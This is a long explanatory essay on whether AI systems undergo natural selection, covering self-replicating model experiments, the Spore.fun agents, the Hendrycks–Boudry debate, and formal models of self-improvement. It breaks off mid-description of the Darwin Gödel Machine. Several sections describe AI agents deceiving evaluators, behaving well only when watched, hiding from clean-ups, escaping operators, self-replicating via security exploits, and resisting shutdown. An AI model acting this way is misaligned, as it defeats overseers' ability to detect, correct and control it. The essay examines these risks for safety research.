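Neural networks usually tolerate small changes to their weights, but these models had fewer than 11,000 weights and had to write a working program of about 2,000 characters without a serious mistake. About 70% of those characters were code and not part of the table, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the code. The organisms lacked the previous experiment's device for directing mutations to the table.

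Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they unexpectedly stopped mutating. In nearly every surviving organism, the same two wrong characters had turned the rest of the line that changes the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so the organisms made exact copies of their weights. All twelve populations arrived at this independently, because an organism that doesn't mutate never has children with fatal mutations. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 more populations by stopping any child identical to its parent from reproducing, but all 80 died out.

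Freitas and Merkle wanted engineers to design replicators that cannot evolve. In these twelve populations, selection itself produced such replicators. Hintze thinks this could happen to any lineage of models that copy their own weights. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates in living things, but never to zero, because perfect accuracy would take too much time and energy and because chance events interfere. A computer, by contrast, can copy a file perfectly with very little of either.

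The argument is persuasive for a lineage that has to produce its own variation, but less so for the AI models on Hugging Face, where developers make the changes and would continue to do so however exactly the files are copied. The block game also never changed. If it had kept changing, populations that had stopped mutating could not have adapted, and others might have overtaken them.

### A real language model teaches a child

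A useful language model stores far more information than fits in one text. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, has 0.6 billion weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which it can no longer access. If it trains a child model from random weights, it has to generate the training text itself.

Hintze fine-tuned the base version of this model to write a genome whose program does this teaching. The program has the parent write a large amount of text, then trains the child on it. For each token, the child learns to match the parent's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which provide more information than the chosen token alone. Occasionally, the program also trains the child to write the genome.

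The child learned the genome much faster than it learned its parent's other abilities. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked and many were exact copies. One child, trained on 800 million tokens, wrote a genome that trained a grandchild. But after 2 billion tokens, the most Hintze tried, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance, averaged over seven benchmarks. For example, guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, so if the parent scored 55%, a child that recovered a third of the margin would score 35%.

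More training would help, but it is unclear how much. A curve that levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin and a straight line that keeps rising fit the results equally well. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, because models trained on the output of other models tend to lose whatever is rare in it. Hintze tested only the first generation of children, so this further loss has not been measured here.

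Teaching is also slow. The child trained on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented professional processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies is infeasible for now. That conclusion applies to the cases Hintze had in mind, an amateur or a model that has escaped its operators' control. A company with a hundred of these cards could train all 100 children in about 16 days. Such a company could afford the experiment, but each generation would still lose knowledge.

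The models in these experiments also lacked the abilities to do all this on their own. Qwen3-0.6B takes little compute to train, but it is too small to write a working genome without help. The smallest model that did write one has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many. Hintze is more worried about tiny models for the time being, because evolving them takes little compute. People could select a small replicator for exploiting a security weakness as easily as for catching blocks.

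### Copying the weights and then training the copy

Hintze discusses a fifth method but did not test it. A model would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts that the lineage would also inherit and alter. The child would start with everything its parent knew and need one round of fine-tuning, and changes to the collection would make the copies vary. This would avoid both the loss of knowledge in teaching and the damage from random changes to the weights. Other researchers have built parts of such a system, such as models that write their own fine-tuning examples, but Hintze knows of none in which the collection itself is inherited, mutated and selected.

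This is the most important gap in the experiments, because developers on Hugging Face already multiply AI models in much the same way, except that people choose the training examples.

Hintze would call a lineage that did this by itself "Lamarckian self-modification" and not Darwinian evolution. But if some collections of text led to more descendants than others, they would still be under selection in Lewontin's sense.

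### Spore.fun

Agents that run on the same weights can still differ in their instructions and memories, and text can replicate even when no weights change. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, reports prompts that lead any language model to reply with something similar to the prompt. Marvin Tong, the founder of the computing network Phala, and his team launched Spore.fun, a public attempt to make whole agents reproduce, on 25 December 2024. Tong's *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024) presented it as a way to reach artificial general intelligence sooner through natural selection.

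The agents lived on cryptocurrency. Each had its own wallet and an account on the social network X, and ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the owner of the machine cannot look into or alter. An agent's life was supposed to go as follows:

1. The new agent issues a coin of its own on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and promotes it on X.
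2. It pays for its computing with money from the coin.
3. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce.
4. If it doesn't get there within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

The project summed up its principles in ten commandments, which 0xjs, a writer for a Chinese cryptocurrency news site, listed in an early report. Under these commandments, only AI could create AI, every agent had to earn its own wealth, and random mutations were to ensure diversity.

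The agents reproduced at first. Hu and Rong, who followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers, counted two children of the original agent, named Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original agent remained. The original agent's coin was worth $1.1 million in total, compared with the $40 million that 0xjs had reported about six days after the launch.

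### What the agents inherited

A child agent received a copy of its parent's settings, such as how often to post and how to handle money. The design called for random changes to these settings at birth. All the agents used the same language model, so their weights did not vary.

Hu and Rong describe two AI agents, Adam and Eve, that had identical settings but soon disagreed in public. When a developer proposed letting the community add traits to the agents' offspring, Adam wrote on X that his children should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute this split, which they call cultural speciation, to the different experiences the agents had stored in their memories over two weeks.

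Different memories could well have had this effect. But a language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it samples its words at random. With one pair of agents and no repetition, there is no way to tell how much the memories contributed.

Tong also wrote the disagreement into two sets of rules, so it did not pass to the next generation through the agents' memories alone. Adam's descendants were to compete without protection from hostile traders. Eve's would accept traits proposed by people and set aside fixed shares of their money for various purposes. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how holders of a parent's coin could also vote on its children's traits and purpose. People therefore supplied much of the variation between the two lines.

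### How far people intervened

People took part at almost every stage of Phala's project, although Phala advertised agents that "evolve without human intervention". They decided which agents would reach $500,000 by buying the coins, and they voted on the traits of offspring. The developers could also turn off any agent.

The developers also had to intervene to keep the experiment from failing. Automated trading programs known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the first supply of each coin as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The earliest generation did not survive this. The developers then wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers wrote another patch that made the agent test coins in several rounds, abandon any that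 attracted suspicious trading, and announce the address only once the buyers looked genuine.

Hu and Rong describe this as an arms race between predator and prey, which fairly describes the conflict. But the agents' defences came from programmers, who saw the problem and rewrote the software for the next generation. The defences did not evolve, since no agent started with a better way of launching coins by chance and left more descendants because of it. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much protection are really evolving in the wild.

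Both X and its users could also interfere with the agents, and a protected processor did not prevent this. Users discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, it entered an agent's memory and the agent began to use it. X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts.

### Did the Spore.fun agents evolve?

The agents differed, passed on their settings and had unequal numbers of offspring, but we lack evidence that some did better because of features they had inherited. Buyers put a lot of money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as the coins existed, before the agents had done much to earn it. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot". Hu and Rong conclude that public excitement affected the agents' success more than any trait in their original design. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between traits and offspring may have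 been close to zero, and thirteen births are too few to measure it.

The outcome doesn't suggest adaptation either. Tong had promised that each generation would be stronger and more efficient than the last. If selection had worked as he promised, improved descendants should have replaced the original agent, but it outlasted all of them. Its early start, at the height of the market's enthusiasm, may be enough to explain why.

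Hu and Rong nevertheless see signs of "an incipient form of cumulative, open-ended adaptation" in how the agents changed with experience. An agent that adjusts its posts to what its followers like is learning, and this becomes evolution only if its offspring inherit the adjustment and some lines spread because of it. The separate rules for Adam's and Eve's descendants might have tested this, but the two lines produced only eleven agents in total before dying out.

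## Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Hintze's populations became better at copying themselves because nothing else counted. Commercial AI models spread only if people want them, which seems to favour models that serve people well. Hendrycks's 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this protection won't last. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems differ, later ones take after earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
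2. Companies and militaries compete so hard that they have to adopt the most effective AI systems, which leaves them little choice about other traits.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about AI agents that work for companies. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The less constrained agent has more options, so it usually earns more, and rivals copy it. Such agents spread even though nobody in the story wants AI systems that break the law. After a few years without mishaps, companies stop checking the agents' work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually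 the agents develop their own successors, and people lose their influence over the next generation as well.

### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps to spread a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. The lancet liver fluke is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. This gets the fluke to the liver it needs, though it doesn't understand what it is doing. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

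A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual. But the relatives it protects share much of its genetic information, so Hendrycks counts its behaviour as selfish at the level of information. For the same reason, he calls AI systems selfish if they help each other but not people.

This definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A cheap translation program that puts translators out of work is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, even if millions of people are glad to have it. Whether selfish AI systems would be dangerous depends on which traits help them spread. Hendrycks expects these to include being useful, but also merely appearing useful, being able to gain influence, and being hard to switch off. If two systems work equally well, an owner is more likely to get rid of the one that can be removed without disrupting the business.

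### Why altruism might not extend to people

Selection often favours helping others. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and concludes that, at best, they would make AI systems kind to each other.

Reciprocity is one explanation for why animals help others. They help those who may return the favour, or help to gain a good reputation. This works only while the other side has something to offer. People can offer AI systems chips, electricity and money as long as people control those resources. Hendrycks expects that AI systems far more capable than any person will gain as little from cooperating with us as we gain from cooperating with ravens.

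Animals also help their relatives. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours this:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random individual to carry the same inherited trait. For full siblings r is ½, so selection favors giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. For two exact copies of an AI system r is 1, so selection favors any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses. A person carries none of the AI system's information, so r is zero and no benefit to the person is large enough for selection to favor the help.

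Groups of cooperators may also do better than other groups. But a group of AI systems would gain from including people only if people contributed something. And animals that cooperate within their group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders.

Hendrycks thinks it would be folly to rely on more intelligent AI systems being more moral. This would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. An AI system that wanted to maximise happiness, for example, might decide to replace people with happier machines.

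All of this concerns altruism in the evolutionary sense, which means helping others to reproduce at a cost to one's own reproduction. An AI system can be helpful without being altruistic in this sense, because answering users' questions well gets it copied. A reader of Hendrycks's paper also objected that evolution produces psychological mechanisms, which can lead to behaviour that brings no reproductive benefit. People probably came to care about others partly because others could return the favour, but many people also care about animals that never will. Similarly, AI systems that learned to be considerate while people were useful to them might remain considerate afterwards.

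The objection is a good one, because it shows that kindness to people could persist after the conditions that first rewarded it are gone. How long it would last depends on how much it reduces copying. If considerate systems left 1% fewer copies than the others, their share would fall from 99% to 1% in roughly 900 rounds of copying. If consideration did not reduce copying at all, selection would not remove it, but it could still decay through drift, like the facts that Hintze's models gradually lost.

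### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely as a reply to Hendrycks. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum, which very different processes can satisfy. To compare such processes, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each dimension stands for a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. The dimensions include:

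- how accurately individuals are copied;
- whether a small change in an individual usually makes only a small difference to its success;
- how much success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck;
- whether reproduction is left to specialised parts, such as eggs and sperm.

Paradigmatic cases of natural selection score high on these dimensions, and marginal cases score low on some. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply without mutating. Empires are marginal too, since they grow and displace each other but don't have offspring.

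AI models differ from the paradigm case of natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a feature can pass from one lineage to another. New versions also often contain large, planned changes. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that intelligent people choose which AI systems to build, keep and release.

A marginal position in Darwinian space does not by itself make a system safe. A computer virus can do great damage without mutating, and Bostrom's nanobot needed only one mutation. The reply to Hendrycks therefore depends mostly on the claim that people do the selecting.

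### What breeders chose in dogs

Dogs vary, inherit their traits and have unequal numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed, or at least did not breed, dogs that attacked them. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". AI systems undergo natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding. But Hendrycks's examples of natural selection producing selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

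Hendrycks defended the broad sense by citing Godfrey-Smith's view that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that the distinction doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but they are clearly right that it greatly affects which traits evolve. Lewontin's conditions alone don't imply that AI systems will become dangerous.

One can still call the genes of cocker spaniels selfish and say that they manipulate people by giving the dogs floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich consider this misleading, because people's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain the trait. Similarly, the satisfaction of its many users could explain the cheap translation program's success without calling the program selfish or manipulative.

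The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily pass this test because developers control how new models are made. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example; it did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and a military could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The popularity of "uncensored" models shows that many users also want models without their makers' restrictions. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it more obedient to its user, not more selfish, but also more useful to criminals.

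Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They accept that after many generations, such systems could be expected to seek dominance and resist being switched off, as Hendrycks fears. In a blog version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry writes that Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich now worries less about evolution but still worries about other risks from AI.

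Even feral systems might not undergo blind selection for long. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent ones would plan their own development. That could still be dangerous, since humans would no longer be making the plans.

### Can competing companies afford to choose?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and answered it in an appendix. He argues that a company that selects against selfish traits may end up with a weaker product than its competitors. Once people depend on a system, they may be unable to replace it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and redesign it to be more secure. In Hendrycks's view, people who must choose the most competitive system are carrying out natural selection.

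Competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer although airlines compete fiercely. Passengers care about safety, and a disaster can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it supplies, although early critics expected competition to make reactors more dangerous.

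These industries had advantages that AI companies may lack. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually find the cause, and customers know they could be on the next plane. Regulators were also responsible for much of the improvement in safety. Hendrycks cites American aviation, where deaths fell by 95% in 20 years, as an example of what regulation can achieve.

An AI agent that breaks rules to earn more for its company might spread under weak enforcement, but the same agent would die out under stronger enforcement, however hard companies compete. Suppose breaking a rule earns the company an extra $100,000 and the fine is $500,000. If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the average fine per violation is $50,000, so the company gains $50,000. If they catch three in ten, the average fine is $150,000 and the company loses $50,000.

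Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Today's systems learn from data, and even their makers don't fully understand them. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders never understood genes either, although breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The change since Deep Blue shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance. That makes unwanted traits harder to notice, but it doesn't show that AI systems have become more selfish.

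War puts even more pressure on people's choices. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders will certainly lose a war unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, which carries a 10% risk of losing control of them. They may well take that risk. Boudry answers that no government wants killer robots that turn on their makers. Both points can be true, because the commanders would select for fighting ability and accept the risk of losing control as a side effect. Disloyalty would spread only if disloyal systems fought better.

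### Breeders and ecosystems

The Hungarian warning of April 2026 came from *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. A major transition is a change in what evolves or in how it passes on information. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

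The PNAS paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment without human control, and selection favours whatever helps them reproduce. Ray's Tierra resembled the ecosystem scenario, except that it was safely confined.

The paper argues that AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The agents can become better at writing code, and so better at improving themselves. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming problems. Because an agent's score largely determines whether it has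 offspring, this is still breeding, even though a machine carries it out.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have a better argument against the comparison with dogs and cattle. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which the three worry will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. A system could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain.

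Boudry replies that chess programs have long been better than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. This shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But developers select AI agents for skill at programming and planning, which, unlike skill at chess, is useful for getting around restrictions on a computer. A general agent with an unwanted aim would therefore be harder to control than a chess program with the same aim, although its skills don't explain where the aim would come from.

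The PNAS paper also objects that nobody centrally controls the copying of open models. Users, hobbyists and competitors all select which models to copy, and some may favour models that hold people's attention or get past content filters. Boudry answers that people domesticated most plants and animals without central control too. Thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties. If AI users have equally varied preferences, they should produce many kinds of AI system rather than one selfish kind.

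This argument is convincing for traits on which users disagree. But other traits could help an AI system spread no matter who is choosing, such as seeming more useful than it is or being hard to replace. Thousands of independent selectors would all tend to favour these traits, mostly without meaning to.

### Selecting what looks obedient

People can select only for what they notice. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong even under full human control, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour are bad at revealing rare but catastrophic failures.

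Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would cause about ten disasters every day.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour, for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but the breeders lived with their dogs and bred them slowly. A dog also can't work out that someone is testing it and behave better until the test is over.

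Boudry and Friederich had already considered AI systems that hide their aims to pass selection. They object that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The objection is fair if the argument depends on a system with a secret plan, but Hendrycks's definition of selfishness doesn't require one. If people reward answers they like, a system can come to flatter them without any aim of its own, and it may then spread further than a more honest one.

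Boudry also argues that today's language models don't really deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else benefits because the deception helps it survive and reproduce. A language model only imitates the deceptive people in its training data, and its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it.

This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's own account of domestication. He writes that AI companies retrain models that show signs of deception and select against it in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend on whether people notice its deception. Boudry also cites the rising scores of new models on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Scores would rise if models had become more trustworthy, but also if they had just become better at passing the tests.

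Testing doesn't necessarily make deception spread, though. In a population of 1,000 candidate agents, 900 might be obedient, 50 openly disobedient and 50 disobedient only when nobody is watching. A test that removes the openly disobedient agents raises the share of secretly disobedient ones only from 5% to 5.3%. If secret disobedience doesn't help them leave more copies, their share stays there. If it lets them leave 10% more copies than the others in each round, they will make up half the population after about 30 rounds. Selection therefore favors deception only if tests miss it and it helps agents leave more copies.

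Boudry and Friederich want evidence that deception would build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. No one has shown this for commercial AI systems, but deception might not need many generations to build up. Boudry believes that a drive for dominance would have to be programmed or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true if selection has to build such behaviour from nothing. By his own account, however, language models can already imitate manipulative and power-hungry people. If some models do this more readily than others, selection only has to make those models more common, which can happen quickly.

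### If some AI systems go feral

All sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The sides disagree about how close such evolution is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could start the ecosystem scenario.

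They also warn that imperfect attempts to control AI reproduction would favour the systems best able to evade control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose ten of a million rogue agents are good at hiding. A clean-up that deletes 99.9% of the ordinary agents and half of the hidden ones leaves about 1,000 ordinary agents and five hidden ones. The hidden agents' share has risen 500-fold, to 0.5%. After a few more clean-ups, almost all the remaining agents would be good at hiding, provided that the survivors multiply between clean-ups and their offspring inherit the ability to hide.

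Boudry thinks some feral AI systems will probably appear one day and accepts that they would be very hard to eradicate. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

The comparison with viruses is more useful than the one with parasites. It suggests that defenders can keep up if they have better resources and respond in time, although ordinary viruses can't think of new ways to attack, as AI systems might. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, which limits how destructive a successful parasite can be, but AI systems that could run their own power plants and chip factories would not depend on people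 in this way.

### When each conclusion follows

Hendrycks's conclusion can hold even if AI systems never escape human control. It follows if they pass on a harmful trait that leads to more copies even after people punish the harm they detect. This advantage must also last long enough for the trait to spread before buyers, regulators or developers change what they reward. Competition makes this outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

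Boudry and Friederich's conclusion follows if people decide which AI systems get copied, can recognise the traits they don't want, and can reject them without losing out to less careful competitors. These conditions hold reasonably well for a chatbot that insults its users, because everyone can see the problem and the company loses customers. They hold much less well for an agent that quietly breaks rules in its owner's favour, because the owner may not notice, or may notice and not object.

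The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem is also less clear than the two names suggest. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose checking each AI deployment for five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own instructions or being fine-tuned.
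4. Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
5. It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or rented computers.

A commercial agent that revises and saves its own instructions, competes for customers, and uses a browser already has four of these properties. Its owner could supply the missing one by giving the agent an account with a cloud provider and permission to start new instances.

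## What happens when AI systems design their successors?

Hendrycks and his critics mostly discuss AI systems that people build and choose, but AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when an AI system improves itself or its successor and the improved version makes further improvements. This process affects how fast a population of AI systems changes and whether its fitness rises at all.

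### Variation with a direction

The changes an AI system makes to its successor usually have an aim, unlike random mutations in DNA, and they can be large. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls language models that rewrite programs "intelligent mutation operators".

Large steps remove one of the main delays in biological evolution. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B could not spread until gene A was common, but a designer can put both into the same successor. The successor can also start with everything its parent has learned, as in Hintze's proposed but untested method, where a model fine-tunes an exact copy of itself.

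Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much time this could save. In their model, every individual takes one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals who took the other leave no offspring. The first action used to succeed 40% of the time, but the environment has changed and it now succeeds 60% of the time. A population grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members taking the first action matches that action's success rate, so the share has to rise from 40% to 60%. At the start, one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already takes the first action 60% of the time. The table shows how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it is losing to the mismatch.

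| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes a tenth of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, but each generation first tries out one new variant | 6.2 |
| The same, but each generation tries out ten variants and keeps the best | 3.9 |

The speed-up partly follows from the assumptions. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so selection alone works only as fast as a very rare lineage can multiply. They also assume that every new variant moves in the right direction, which real designers can't guarantee.

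### From random mutation to a tree of designs

Harris asks a more basic question, which is whether self-designing AI systems have to become fitter at all. The starting point is a standard model from biology:

y(t+1) = Q F y(t)

Here y(t) lists how many individuals of each type exist in generation t. The matrix F contains the fitness of each type, and Q contains the probabilities that a parent of one type has offspring of another. Suppose 100 A's leave two offspring each, 100 B's leave one each, and one offspring in ten mutates into the other type. Multiplying by F gives 200 offspring of A's and 100 of B's. Multiplying by Q then turns 20 of the first group into B's and 10 of the second into A's, so the next generation has 190 A's and 110 B's.

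The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. The increase per generation is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, and a variance can't be negative. In the example, average fitness would rise from 1.5 to 1.67 in the first generation and eventually approach 2, when almost everyone is an A. With mutation, the population settles at about 82% A's and an average fitness of 1.82, so a population that started with only A's would become less fit.

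In biology, mutation can cause a very fit type to lose to a less fit one if nearly all of the fitter type's mutants are feeble, while the other type's mutants do almost as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

Harris keeps the equation but changes what Q stands for. The possible programs now form an infinite tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin and no design appears twice, so the population can't settle into a fixed mixture of types as the A's and B's do. The number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has over two trillion digits, which leaves plenty of room for new designs. The programs determine Q, but people still determine F by allotting computing power.

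Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, average fitness falls in every generation and selection has no improved designs to act on. A fall can also be temporary if a worse design later leads to a much better one.

A program's long-run success therefore depends on all its descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the descendants multiply per generation over a very long time. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. X's lineage grows to 3 and stays there, while Y's goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and is ahead by the third generation. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a program called the Huxley-Gödel Machine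 already uses a similar measure to guide the evolution of AI agents. The measure is based on an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

### When fitness has to rise

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself.

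Locking works because it preserves every success. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9 in every generation, so any part of the population that grows more slowly shrinks to a negligible share. If a better design appears and gets locked, the 1.9 line shrinks in the same way. Without locking, average fitness can rise and fall forever, even if programs have a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves. If there is no upper limit on fitness, a few extremely successful programs can keep producing large numbers of failed offspring with no fitness at all.

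Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness never falls, but only among existing types. Harris's theorem covers designs that don't exist yet, but it allows setbacks along the way and gives no timescale.

AI companies can easily meet the locking condition by storing old versions and continuing to run exact copies of them. The other assumptions are less realistic. In the model, a program's fitness never changes, but a real AI system may lose customers when their needs change. Harris also leaves out merging, communication between AI systems, and any response to what people or other systems do.

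### Lineages that choose how many copies to run

Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, gives lineages a more active part. A "strategic replicator" in this theory is a lasting lineage with a goal and a budget, which decides how many copies to run and of what kind. The copies are temporary workers. A lineage that gets a better return on its computing power receives more of it. Vallier makes five assumptions:

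1. Lineages compete for limited resources.
2. They choose their mix of agents to serve their goals.
3. Their fitness depends on performance.
4. Selection shifts capacity towards fitter lineages.
5. New types appear only rarely.

If lineages also don't affect each other too strongly, average fitness rises and types that do consistently worse than others disappear. If they affect each other more strongly, the system can cycle endlessly. A lineage normally ends up with no more kinds of agent than it has resource limits. If only computing power and memory are limited, for example, it will usually run one or two kinds.

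The assumption that innovation is rare explains much of the contrast with Harris. If new types seldom appear, selection has time to sort the existing ones, which is close to the situation in Fisher's theorem. AI systems that redesign themselves in every generation don't fit this assumption well.

Vallier also proves an "alignment impossibility" theorem. If AI systems can change their goals, their way of replicating and the rules of selection without restriction, they can escape any stable state, including one that suits people. Vallier concludes that giving AI agents a good character won't be enough under selection pressure, and that people need to limit what the agents can modify. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on stability alone, but it doesn't show that an escape is likely. The proof checker Lean has fully verified two of the theory's seven main results. The other five, including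 this one, rest on standard mathematics that Vallier took as given. Lean can't check whether the theory's assumptions describe real AI systems.

### Selection for deception

Whatever gets a program computing power counts as fitness in Harris's model, whether or not it is useful to people. If people judge programs by talking to them, a program can do well by being capable or by misleading its judges. Harris represents this as a sum:

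f = f_C + f_D

An AI system's evaluation score can come partly from real capability and partly from deceiving its evaluators. Suppose a deceptive system gets 8 points for capability and 4 for deception, while an honest system gets all of its 10 points for capability. If the two start in equal numbers and people copy each in proportion to its total score every round, the deceptive system makes up over 90% of the population after 13 rounds. If the test measured only capability, the honest system would lead by 10 points to 8 and pass 90% after 10 rounds.

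With only these two systems, the more deceptive one wins even though it is less capable. In the full model, the population ends up both capable and deceptive. If the two traits evolve independently, a system with 10 points for capability and 4 for deception will eventually appear and beat the other two. Harris proves that, with locking and an upper limit on fitness, capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values.

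The result depends on deception continuing to help systems get selected, which it won't if people catch and punish it often enough. Harris does not model evaluators who learn from their mistakes, and instead suggests taking human judgement out of the selection process. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, but it wouldn't select against deceptive systems. On a purely objective test, a deceptive system with 10 and 4 scores the same as an honest one with 10 and 0, so random drift would determine which became more common.

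### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programming offers some of the most objective tests available, because a computer can run the code and check the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry regards as automated breeding, relies on such tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. A fixed rule picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
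2. The agent looks at the records of its own test, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code.
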